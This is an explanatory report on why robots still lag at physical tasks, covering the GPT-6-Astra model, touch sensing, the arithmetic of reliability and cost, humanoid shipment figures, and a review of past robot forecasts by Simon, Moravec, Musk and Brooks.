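According to Moravec's paradox, machines struggle with physical skills that even a one-year-old has. A one-year-old can pick up a block and drop it into a bowl, and so can Astra, which learned mostly from text and images. That weakens the paradox considerably, because finding an object in an ordinary room and reaching for it were among the skills Moravec thought were hard for machines.

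The same model also provides some of the best evidence *for* the paradox. According to 机器之心, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their rules. Huxiu reports that Astra succeeded about 10% of the time on a physical puzzle that required precise contact. Most people would find the physical puzzle much easier than ARC-AGI-3.

The simplest way to reconcile these results is to divide Moravec's category in two. Seeing and reaching have become much easier for machines, while their control of force during contact has improved less. Moravec grouped perception and movement because both had evolved over a long time. The results also fit a further explanation, that AI learns most easily from what people have recorded. The internet has many pictures of blocks and bowls but almost no measurements of the forces on a plug.

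If the main problem is missing recordings, physical contact should become easier for robots once companies collect enough force and touch data. If contact is hard because it takes enormous computation, even good data may not be enough for a model small enough to react quickly. Generalist leans towards the second view, pointing out that robot models stopped absorbing new data at around a billion parameters, whereas earlier researchers had seen this in language models with around ten million. The comparison is suggestive, but the models and data differed in too many other ways for it to settle the matter.

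Plug insertion, too, depends on more than touch, since some of Astra's failures came from a bad grip or a poor view. Astra's successor became much better with the tongs without any new sense of touch. Better vision and reasoning may therefore be enough for some tasks that seem to require touch.

### Hands with eighty pressure points

Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks notes that one German manufacturer, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Suction cups are also common, especially for packages. Hands with jointed fingers look more capable, but Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made them strong and durable enough for industrial work.

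Makers of humanlike hands face a trade-off between size and sensing. A hand the size of a person's can copy human movements more directly, which makes recordings of people more useful, but it has less room for sensors than a larger hand. The Nomura report says people in the industry considered only one Chinese manufacturer's hand to be truly human-sized. Even a leading hand of that size has only about 80 pressure-sensing points, compared with the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand.

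The number of sensors matters less than what they can measure. Suppose a robot holds a glass of water between two fingers. The glass stays in place as long as

*T* ≤ *μN*,

where *N* is how hard each finger squeezes, *T* is the sideways pull on each finger from the weight of the glass, and *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. If the glass weighs three newtons, each finger supports 1.5. With a dry glass and a *μ* of 0.5, each finger must squeeze with at least three newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, each must squeeze with six.

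A sensor that measures only pressure gives the same reading of three newtons for a dry glass and a wet one, even if the wet one is about to fall. According to Nomura's summary, the pressure sensors in current robot hands can't detect sideways force or slipping, and electronic skins still measure sideways force poorly. A person's fingertips detect the first small vibrations of a slip, so the hand can tighten before the glass moves far. A robot without that sense can squeeze everything harder, which works for a glass but would crush a ripe strawberry.

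Better sensors would also have to produce data that models can learn from. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The recordings combine a skilled person's movements with simultaneous touch data from the robot's fingers. Collecting millions of hours this way would require many gloves, and the recordings might suit only similar robot hands.

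OpenAI is investing in hardware as well as general models. According to Huxiu, by 19 September it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, including work on sensors, motors and gears. It was also hiring people to run a large robot environment that would collect data continuously. These jobs suggest that OpenAI still expects to need better robot bodies and more physical data, even though it may have decided that robotics needs no separate research team.

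When a robot fails at a task, such as inserting a plug, one way to find the main obstacle is to have a person steer the same robot using only its cameras. If the person succeeds, the robot's sensors are good enough and its model needs to improve. If a skilled operator also fails, a smarter model may not help until the robot has better hands.

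## How reliable and cheap must a robot be, and what do robots do at work today?

Better hands and models would let robots attempt more kinds of work, but a buyer also needs a robot to finish whole jobs, day after day, for less than those jobs are worth.

### Why 95% per step is too low

Suppose clearing up after breakfast takes 20 steps, such as picking up a plate or closing a cupboard, and a robot has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the job only about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it needs about 99.95% per step, or one failed step in 2,000.

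Recovery makes these targets much easier to reach. If *p* is the chance that a step succeeds at first and *r* is the chance that the robot repairs a failed step, then the chance that the step ends well is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

and the chance of finishing a chore of *n* steps is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors leaves only 1% of steps wrong, so *q* is 99%. Its chance of finishing the chore rises from 36% to 82%, although its first attempts are no better than before.

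| Share of errors repaired | Chores finished at 95% per step | Chores finished at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.8% |

A robot has to notice an error before it can repair it. If it notices 90% of its errors and fixes 90% of those, it repairs 81% of them. GPT-6-Astra sometimes failed to notice its errors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated jigsaw task in which the model reported that four pieces formed the required rectangle when there were still gaps between them. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart.

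The same team's results show how much extra time to recover from mistakes can help a robot. LIBERO-Ultra-Long is a simulated test in which the robot performs 9 to 16 skills in a row. Astra finished 74 of 90 attempts within the normal step limit, and 15 of the other 16 when allowed up to ten times as many steps. For a chain of 12 skills, that is like raising the success rate per skill from 98.4% to 99.9%. Some of those 15 attempts may only have been slow, so the gain may not come entirely from repairing mistakes.

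All these calculations assume that failing at one step doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the next, and that a repair puts everything back as it was. Both assumptions often fail in real chores. In a simulated assembly task, for example, Astra dropped a peg on the floor and judged that the peg was out of reach.

Dependence between steps can also raise the overall success rate. Suppose a robot gets every step right in half of all kitchens and 90% of steps right in the rest. It averages 95% per step, but it finishes the 20-step chore 56% of the time instead of 36%, because it always succeeds in the first half. If a company could identify those kitchens in advance, it could sell the robot to those households.

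### What a failure costs

How reliable a robot must be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a finished chore is worth $10 to a household, each attempt costs $2, and each failure costs *L* dollars to put right. The robot is worth using if

10*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 2,

where *p* is now the chance of finishing the whole chore. If a failure leaves some towels to refold, at a cost of $5, the robot needs to succeed only 47% of the time. If a typical failure breaks $50 worth of dishes, it needs 87%. If it floods the kitchen and does $2,000 of damage, it needs 99.6%.

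This helps to explain why modest reliability might be enough for some housework. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. They think households care less about the success rate on each task than about how many tasks the robot can do and whether it can handle changes in the home, such as new pans. But 90% would be far too low for using a stove unattended.

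Small differences in reliability change how many attendants a warehouse needs for its robots. A robot that handles 500 items an hour with 99% reliability fails five times an hour. If an attendant takes two minutes to deal with each failure, that person can look after six robots. At 99.9%, the same person can look after 60. If the attendant earns $30 an hour, the hourly cost of an attendant falls from $5 to 50 cents per robot.

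### The cost of each task

The table applies the GPT-6-Astra team's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens to three groups of simulated tasks at the normal step limit. The times a person would take are rough assumptions, and the wage is again $30 an hour.

| Task | Astra's computing | Astra's time | Person's time | Person's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one grocery item in a basket | $0.28 | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | $0.04 |
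| Two-part kitchen job, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it | $1.04 | 53 minutes | 20 seconds | $0.17 |
| Chain of 9 to 16 skills | $8.89 | 111 minutes | 2 minutes | $1.00 |

Astra's computing alone therefore costs roughly six to nine times as much as a person. This excludes the cost of the robot and about two dollars for preparing notes on each new task, though a robot can reuse the notes when it repeats a task.

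About 98% of the tokens were "cached input", meaning earlier text and pictures that the model read again. This probably explains why the longest tasks cost so much. If each decision adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it every time, 50 decisions use about 1.3 million tokens and 100 use about 5 million, so doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the cost. A model that kept a short summary instead of the full history could cut its costs even if the price of tokens stayed the same.

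The price of equally capable computing would fall to match wages on these tasks in about three years if it halved every year, and in less than one year if it fell tenfold every year.

Cheaper tokens wouldn't make Astra fast enough for a factory, though. A worker on the BMW loading station mentioned earlier would earn about 31 cents in one 37-second cycle, slightly more than Astra's computing cost for putting an item in a basket. But the worker would complete 29 cycles in the time Astra takes to do that, so a factory would need about 29 robots to keep up with one person.

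A slow robot is less of a problem in a home. Rivière and Denain put the average price of a professional cleaner's visit in the United States at $175, so a $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years. If each visit involved 100 small jobs and computing cost a dollar per job, the saving would fall to $75 a week and the robot would take five years to pay for itself. At Astra's speed of 53 minutes per job, those jobs would take 88 hours, more than half the week.

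A trained policy avoids most of these costs because it is small enough to run on the robot or a nearby computer. Its main cost is paying people to record demonstrations beforehand. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in one set of difficult tests. At about $100 an hour, which is within Nomura's range for teleoperation, nine hours would cost about $900. If Astra costs a dollar per attempt, the trained policy becomes cheaper after about 900 attempts, assuming both work equally well. On these figures, a trained policy suits repetitive work such as folding towels all day, but a general-purpose model would be cheaper for jobs that come up rarely.

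### Fourteen tasks, from warehouses to kitchens

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow scripts.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | Picking varied items in warehouses; navigating underwater |
| In pilot projects | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
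| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The pattern fits the earlier evidence about contact. A robot can be ten centimetres off course without trouble when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Robots also do best in surroundings arranged for them. The ratings date from before Astra and Figure's Helix 2.5, so some are probably too low now. But the later tests used simulations or fairly short trials, which can't establish that a robot is ready for commercial production.

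The strongest evidence that robots can do useful, autonomous handling comes from warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in an area closed to people, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets into and out of storage at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that Rivière and Denain estimate costs $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

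Robots also do simple, repetitive work in laundries. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, a Dyna robot folded over 850 napkins without human help, with a 99.4% success rate and at about 60% of human speed. The towels are similar all day, so the robot doesn't need to handle the variety of items in a family's laundry.

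The Chinese battery maker CATL says its factory humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That is more impressive because the cables twist and sag, but the figure comes from the company itself. Astra, a general model, failed all 11 of its attempts to plug something in, which suggests that a machine prepared for one job can far outperform a general model at that job.

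Figure's robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina is one of the better-documented humanoid pilots. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over 11 months. That is one part every 50 seconds on average, for about 26 hours a week. At $30 an hour, 1,250 hours of human work would cost $37,500. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's next model at $130,000. A robot at that price would have cost about 3.5 times as much as the human work, though the project may have taught Figure a great deal.

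MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Half the speed could be enough, because a robot that works at half speed for 20 hours does as much as a person does in ten. But it would need to run without supervision, and a slow robot can hold up everyone else on an assembly line.

### Why homes are behind

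Robot vacuums and lawnmowers are the main autonomous robots that households buy, with a combined market of about $10 billion. Robots with arms are still much less dependable. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure's dishwasher robot handled plates and glasses but not small cutlery.

Cooking was among the least advanced tasks in the Epoch survey. Robots had grilled meat, made an omelette and prepared a peanut butter sandwich, but each had learned one narrow job. People often peeled and cut the ingredients first. None of the robots had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on ones it already knew.

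In the 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR, the simulated household benchmark, the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks. Stanford HAI says that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, but its figure comes from this simulation. On RLBench, a simulated test of short tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the best method reached 89.4%. A robot with an 89.4% chance of completing each task would complete 19 in a row about 12% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the length of household chores could account for much of the gap.

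Astra completed 37.0% of the BEHAVIOR tasks in October 2026, using notes from demonstrations. The conditions differed from those of the 2025 competition, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the competition's 12% now looks out of date even as a simulated result. Neither score measures how often a robot would succeed in a real home.

### Counting humanoids

Humanoid production has grown very quickly, though nobody knows exactly how many robots companies have shipped. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a figure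 of more than 40,000 from the head of a Chinese industry body. The highest count is more than twice the lowest, perhaps partly because some counters include robots with wheels instead of legs.

Counterpoint's own counts are probably more useful for tracking growth. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* estimates that customers worldwide installed 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) both report that companies shipped 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, bringing that year's total to more than 38,000.

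Two Chinese companies make most of these robots. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of the year, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000. American companies get much of the attention but ship far fewer. Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026).

Unitree's R1 starts at $4,900 and its larger G1 at $13,500. The Norwegian company 1X offers its household robot, Neo, for about $20,000 or $499 a month. If Neo did two hours of useful work a day, the rental would come to about $8 an hour, compared with less than $1 if it did 20 hours. Even a robot with a low price can therefore be an expensive source of labour if it can do only a few chores.

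Few humanoid robots go to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together received only about 4,000 robots. By comparison, MERICS puts China's annual production of industrial robots at 556,000. Most of these are fixed machines built for a single purpose.

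TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% of shipments were for industrial and commercial use. That could be consistent with Counterpoint's figures if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events. Eastmoney's report adds that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Greeting visitors can be a real job, but it requires much less skill at handling objects than making breakfast does.

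### Autonomous or remotely operated?

A robot that works long hours may have a person steering it. Stanford HAI reports that AgiBot runs about 100 teleoperated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, mainly to collect data. Together they could record up to 1,700 hours of movement a day, which is valuable for training but isn't evidence that the robots can work alone.

Some companies combine autonomous and remote operation. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but says that many unusual situations required a remote operator. A 1X film of Neo watering plants doesn't appear to show autonomous work, according to Rivière and Denain. Remote operation can still be profitable if one person can help ten robots. If every robot needs its own operator, the employer still pays for a worker and has to buy the robot as well.

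Companies would give buyers much better evidence by publishing how many tasks their robots completed and how often a person stepped in. Agility Robotics offers part of this. Its humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, or storage bins, under a paid contract with the logistics company GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). New Market Pitch sells market reports, so its figure should be treated with some caution. One employee moving a tote every 30 seconds would move 100,000 in about five months of full-time work.

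### Can robot makers stay in business?

Selling humanoids can already be profitable. Unitree made 387 million yuan (about $58 million) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot's revenue in the first half of the year was close to 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. That is about $31,000 per robot shipped, though some of the revenue probably came from other products and services. Profits from selling robots to laboratories and event companies don't show that the robots save their users money.

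Other makers have failed. iRobot, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, sold tens of millions of robots, most of them Roomba vacuum cleaners, but filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of competition from cheaper rivals. Its robots worked autonomously, but that alone didn't protect the business. K-Scale Labs, an American start-up developing a low-cost humanoid, closed in November 2025 before delivering its main product. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks also co-founded, closed in 2018 after its easily trained factory robots sold poorly.

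These failures matter to customers too, because a household robot needs repairs and software updates for years, and its owner may lose both if the maker closes. Renting reduces that risk for the customer, but the maker must then pay for the robots long before the rent covers their cost.

### From a good drive to a driverless taxi

Self-driving cars are the best-measured example of how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a service that works unattended. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they handled the accelerator and brakes. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA. In 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's cars. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service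 to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

| Demonstration | Years until Waymo's public driverless service |
|---|---|
| Steering across the United States, 1995 | 25 |
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 |
| Passenger alone on public roads, 2015 | 5 |

So the delay depends heavily on what the demonstration already included. The 1995 drive had people on board who could take over, while the passenger in 2015 could not have driven the car. A film of a robot with an engineer standing nearby is closer to the 1995 drive.

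Once driverless service worked, it grew quickly. Waymo's paid trips in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Nationwide, about 2,500 Waymo cars made 450,000 trips a week, or 180 per car. In China, Apollo Go's yearly trips rose from 1.5 million in 2022 to about 11 million in 2025. Trip counts are much more informative than the number of cars built because they measure completed work. The services still operate mostly in areas with good weather, and people can help a car remotely when necessary.

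Part of the delay came from having to show that accidents were rare enough. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. Driverless cars would need to go about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower. By the same calculation, a robot would need to complete only about 300 chores in a row without a failure to show that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. At five chores a day, one household could complete that test in two months.

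Household robots could therefore prove themselves faster than cars, at least on chores where mistakes can't cause serious harm. Cooking would take longer to prove safe, because showing that a robot starts fewer than one fire per million meals would take about three million meals without a fire. Homes are also less predictable than roads, which have lanes, signs and shared rules, while every kitchen is laid out differently. And a household robot has to handle objects, whereas a car mainly has to avoid touching them.

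Robot makers have one advantage over the developers of driverless cars, because they can start with chores where mistakes do little harm. If a robot folds 90% of the towels properly, someone has to refold only a tenth of them, whereas a car that drives safely on 90% of its trips can't work as a driverless taxi.

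## How accurate were earlier forecasts about robots?

Since at least 1960, people have predicted when capable robots would arrive, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the famous forecasts were too early. A few were too late, and in 2026 some roboticists admitted they had underestimated AI.

### Simon's twenty years

The best-known forecast comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. The twenty years ran out in 1980, or in 1985 at the latest, when machines still couldn't clean a house or drive a taxi.

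Simon also predicted which jobs people would keep. He reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are *relatively* best at. Suppose a machine can process invoices 100 times as fast as a person but load a lorry only twice as fast. While machines are scarce, their owners will use them for invoices, and people will go on loading lorries. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, and in work that depends on dealing with others face to face.

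Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well". Simon was right about who would do the work, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected people to load the lorry because machines, though able to do it, would be more useful elsewhere. In fact, machines couldn't load it, at least not in an ordinary yard.

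Simon also said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Moravec's lizard

Hans Moravec based his dates on computing power. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* in December 1999 that by 2010 "we will see mobile robots as big as people". He expected them to have minds like a lizard's and do simple chores, such as dusting and taking out the garbage. By 2040 he expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". These were the first and last of his four generations of robots, so if the generations were evenly spaced, the middle two would arrive around 2020 and 2030.

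The calculation behind these dates starts with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. One layer of it detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so scaling up by weight gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion. A lizard-like robot would need only five billion instructions a second.

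In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his estimates had changed over thirty years.

| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When computers would reach that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | About 2000, with as much effort as weapons laboratories make |
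| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 to 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The early dates depended on a huge research project that nobody funded. Moravec's forecast barely changed when he relied on the falling price of ordinary computers instead, even though he raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to be fast enough in the 2020s, which was about right. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that can do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second, though only on highly repetitive work.

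Robots improved more slowly than computers. In 1991 Moravec thought another decade of progress in computing should make "reptile-like sensory and motor competence" possible, which meant about 2001. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2010, and in slides from about 2000 he predicted robots that could do most simple chores for 2020. Such robots are still not on sale. He was more accurate about vacuum cleaners, predicting in the same talk that small robot vacuums would arrive around 2005. The Roomba went on sale in 2002.

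Moravec's estimate for the lizard was probably too low. A neural network does about two calculations per parameter each time it runs, so the seven-billion-parameter planner in Figure's first Helix model needs at least 100 billion calculations a second. That's 20 times Moravec's estimate for a robot that could do simple chores, and Helix couldn't do most of those chores.

He also seems to have got the order wrong. He expected human-like reasoning to come last, after robots had mastered chores and learned from experience. GPT-6-Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game but can't reliably plug something in.

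Moravec wrote that if computing power isn't enough, we will someday find skills that robots still lack even when their computers match a whole brain. Computers have now roughly reached his figure, and robots still lack many skills. This doesn't settle whether computing power is enough, because his figure assumed very efficient programs, and today's may waste most of their computing power.

### Optimus, always next year

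Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, has set several targets for its humanoid robot, Optimus. In January 2025 he forecast that Tesla would build 10,000 that year, according to 尝鲜派 (2026), in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, though he said at the time that several thousand was more likely. Outside estimates put Tesla's 2025 shipments at a few hundred at most, and in January 2026 Musk acknowledged that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

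Tesla did start production at its Fremont factory in October 2026. On the same day, Musk said that customers outside Tesla would have to wait until about the end of 2027, and that a rate of 20,000 robots a week was at least a year away (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). At that rate, Tesla would make more humanoids in two weeks than the world shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The company didn't disclose how many it had made so far.

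Musk's latest target, set in December, is for Tesla's Optimus robot to reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026) notes that this is the same date Musk gave in October and that he did not say how many robots would be built. Without a number, it will be hard to tell whether Tesla has met the target.

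Other claims have no date, so nobody can ever show that they were late. Musk said in October 2025 that Optimus could probably achieve "5x the productivity of a person per year", according to a profile of Rodney Brooks in the Deccan Herald. A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot working at human speed would have to run almost nonstop to achieve this.

### Brooks keeps score

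Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up pretty well but he was "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. That year was 2030 for dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, it was 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

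In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from mid-2026, Brooks marks two "no earlier than 2028" predictions about robots as correct, 18 months early. One was for a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. The other was for a robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door. Brooks had seen no solid demonstration of either.

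He also says his 2030 and 2035 dates for the home robot are "in real danger", because companies film their humanoids on what amount to movie sets. That criticism seems too harsh on Figure, which tested its robots in 30 real homes in 2026. But the robots finished 56% of chores in those homes, which is far short of coping with almost any home in the country.

A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right. Brooks's forecast for the package robot will be correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2090. His record is good evidence that the hype of 2018 was wrong, but it is little help in predicting when these robots will arrive. Forecasts with a latest date are riskier, and Brooks did worse on some of those. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, which hasn't happened.

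At least one of Brooks's predictions looks too pessimistic. He said that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already does this. Brooks still counts the prediction as open, because Waymo's staff can send commands to a stuck car and the company pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open.

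He has a point. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do that the replies were delayed and stopped cars blocked junctions. But most people who read the prediction in 2018 would have expected to wait until 2032 for the rides that Waymo now sells.

Brooks also says he entirely missed the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates this as growth of 38% a year. Even a sceptic with decades of experience can underestimate how fast a company will scale up its use of a complicated machine.

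### Astra surprises the roboticists

In recent years, AI has often advanced faster than forecasters expected. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and more than 50% in 2025, but AI reached 50% in the middle of 2022. Other forecasts have overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years, but hospitals still employ them.

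Astra caused a similar surprise in robotics. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October 2026 that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*. His company had done no training, yet a GPT model could direct its robot to find the right paint on a palette, change colours and wash the brushes. In August, Wang had expected general-purpose robots in two to three years, but by October he said one to two. Unitree sells robot bodies, so he stands to gain if someone else's model can supply the intelligence.

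Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, changed his mind for a more specific reason. He said that upgrading a language model usually didn't enable robots to do things they couldn't do before. Astra was an exception. When Xu's team split the end of a flower's stem so that it wouldn't fit into a vase, Astra pinched the two halves together before pushing the stem in. Another person in the industry told 数智前线 that companies had prepared for new kinds of robot model, but few had expected a general-purpose language model to overtake them.

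Chen Boyuan, who founded a robotics start-up, was not convinced. He found that Astra could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup, and concluded that robots need their own models.

These reactions are weaker evidence than a dated forecast. Of these people, only Wang is on record with a date that Astra proved wrong, and people can easily exaggerate their surprise afterwards. OpenAI's decision to break up its robotics team is stronger evidence, because at the start of the year its researchers had expected a different route to capable robots.

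### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Stated criterion | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's power | 2020s | About right |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots do simple chores | 2010 | Wrong |
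| Moravec, about 2000 | Robots can run programs for most simple chores | 2020 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | A mobile machine has human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Musk, January 2025 | Tesla builds 10,000 Optimus robots | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, December 2026 | Tesla makes Optimus at scale | Late 2027 | Not yet due |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis stop wherever passengers like | Not before 2032 | Too late, though Brooks disagrees |
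| Brooks, 2018 | A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Forecasters for Steinhardt, 2021 | AI scores over 50% on MATH | 2025 | Came true in 2022 |
| Wang, August 2026 | General-purpose robots arrive | 2028 to 2029 | Not yet due, since moved a year earlier |

### Do demonstrations mislead forecasters?

One explanation for the early forecasts is that people see a robot do something once and assume robots will soon do it every day. Brooks gives the example of a 2019 film in which a humanoid climbs out of a van and carries a package to someone's front step. Seven years later, he says, robots are not much closer to doing this for real.

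Moravec learned from companies that sold mobile robots in the 1980s and 1990s how wide the gap can be between a successful trial and reliable use. Customers wanted six months without trouble, and they sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A robot that gets stuck at random, once a month on average, has a 37% chance of getting through a one-month trial without a problem but only a 0.25% chance of getting through six months. A customer can therefore see an honest trial go well and still learn almost nothing about how the robot will do over the next six months.

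This explains the package robot and probably some of today's excitement about humanoids, but not Simon's or Moravec's forecasts. Simon had no impressive robot to mislead him, and Moravec knew how badly the robots of his day performed.

### Was intelligence the missing part?

Moravec explained the delay in robots differently. He wrote in 1999 that mechanical arms were already good enough for manual work and only the "brain" was missing. If he was right, the old failures are weak evidence about the next few years, because Astra can see, plan and correct its mistakes in ways no earlier robot could.

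This view has good support, since people already do skilled work through remote-controlled arms. Even touch may depend partly on intelligence. Researchers at Tsinghua gave Astra a few demonstrations and pictures from touch sensors on the gripper, and its average success rate on one set of tasks rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, according to 数智前线. Its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%.

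But Tesla's latest delay came after Astra's release. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk blamed the hands and durability as well as the AI. Hardware is also a problem in elderly care. Brooks points out that makers are building lighter humanoids, probably because these do less harm when they fall, but a light robot isn't strong enough to support a person getting out of bed.

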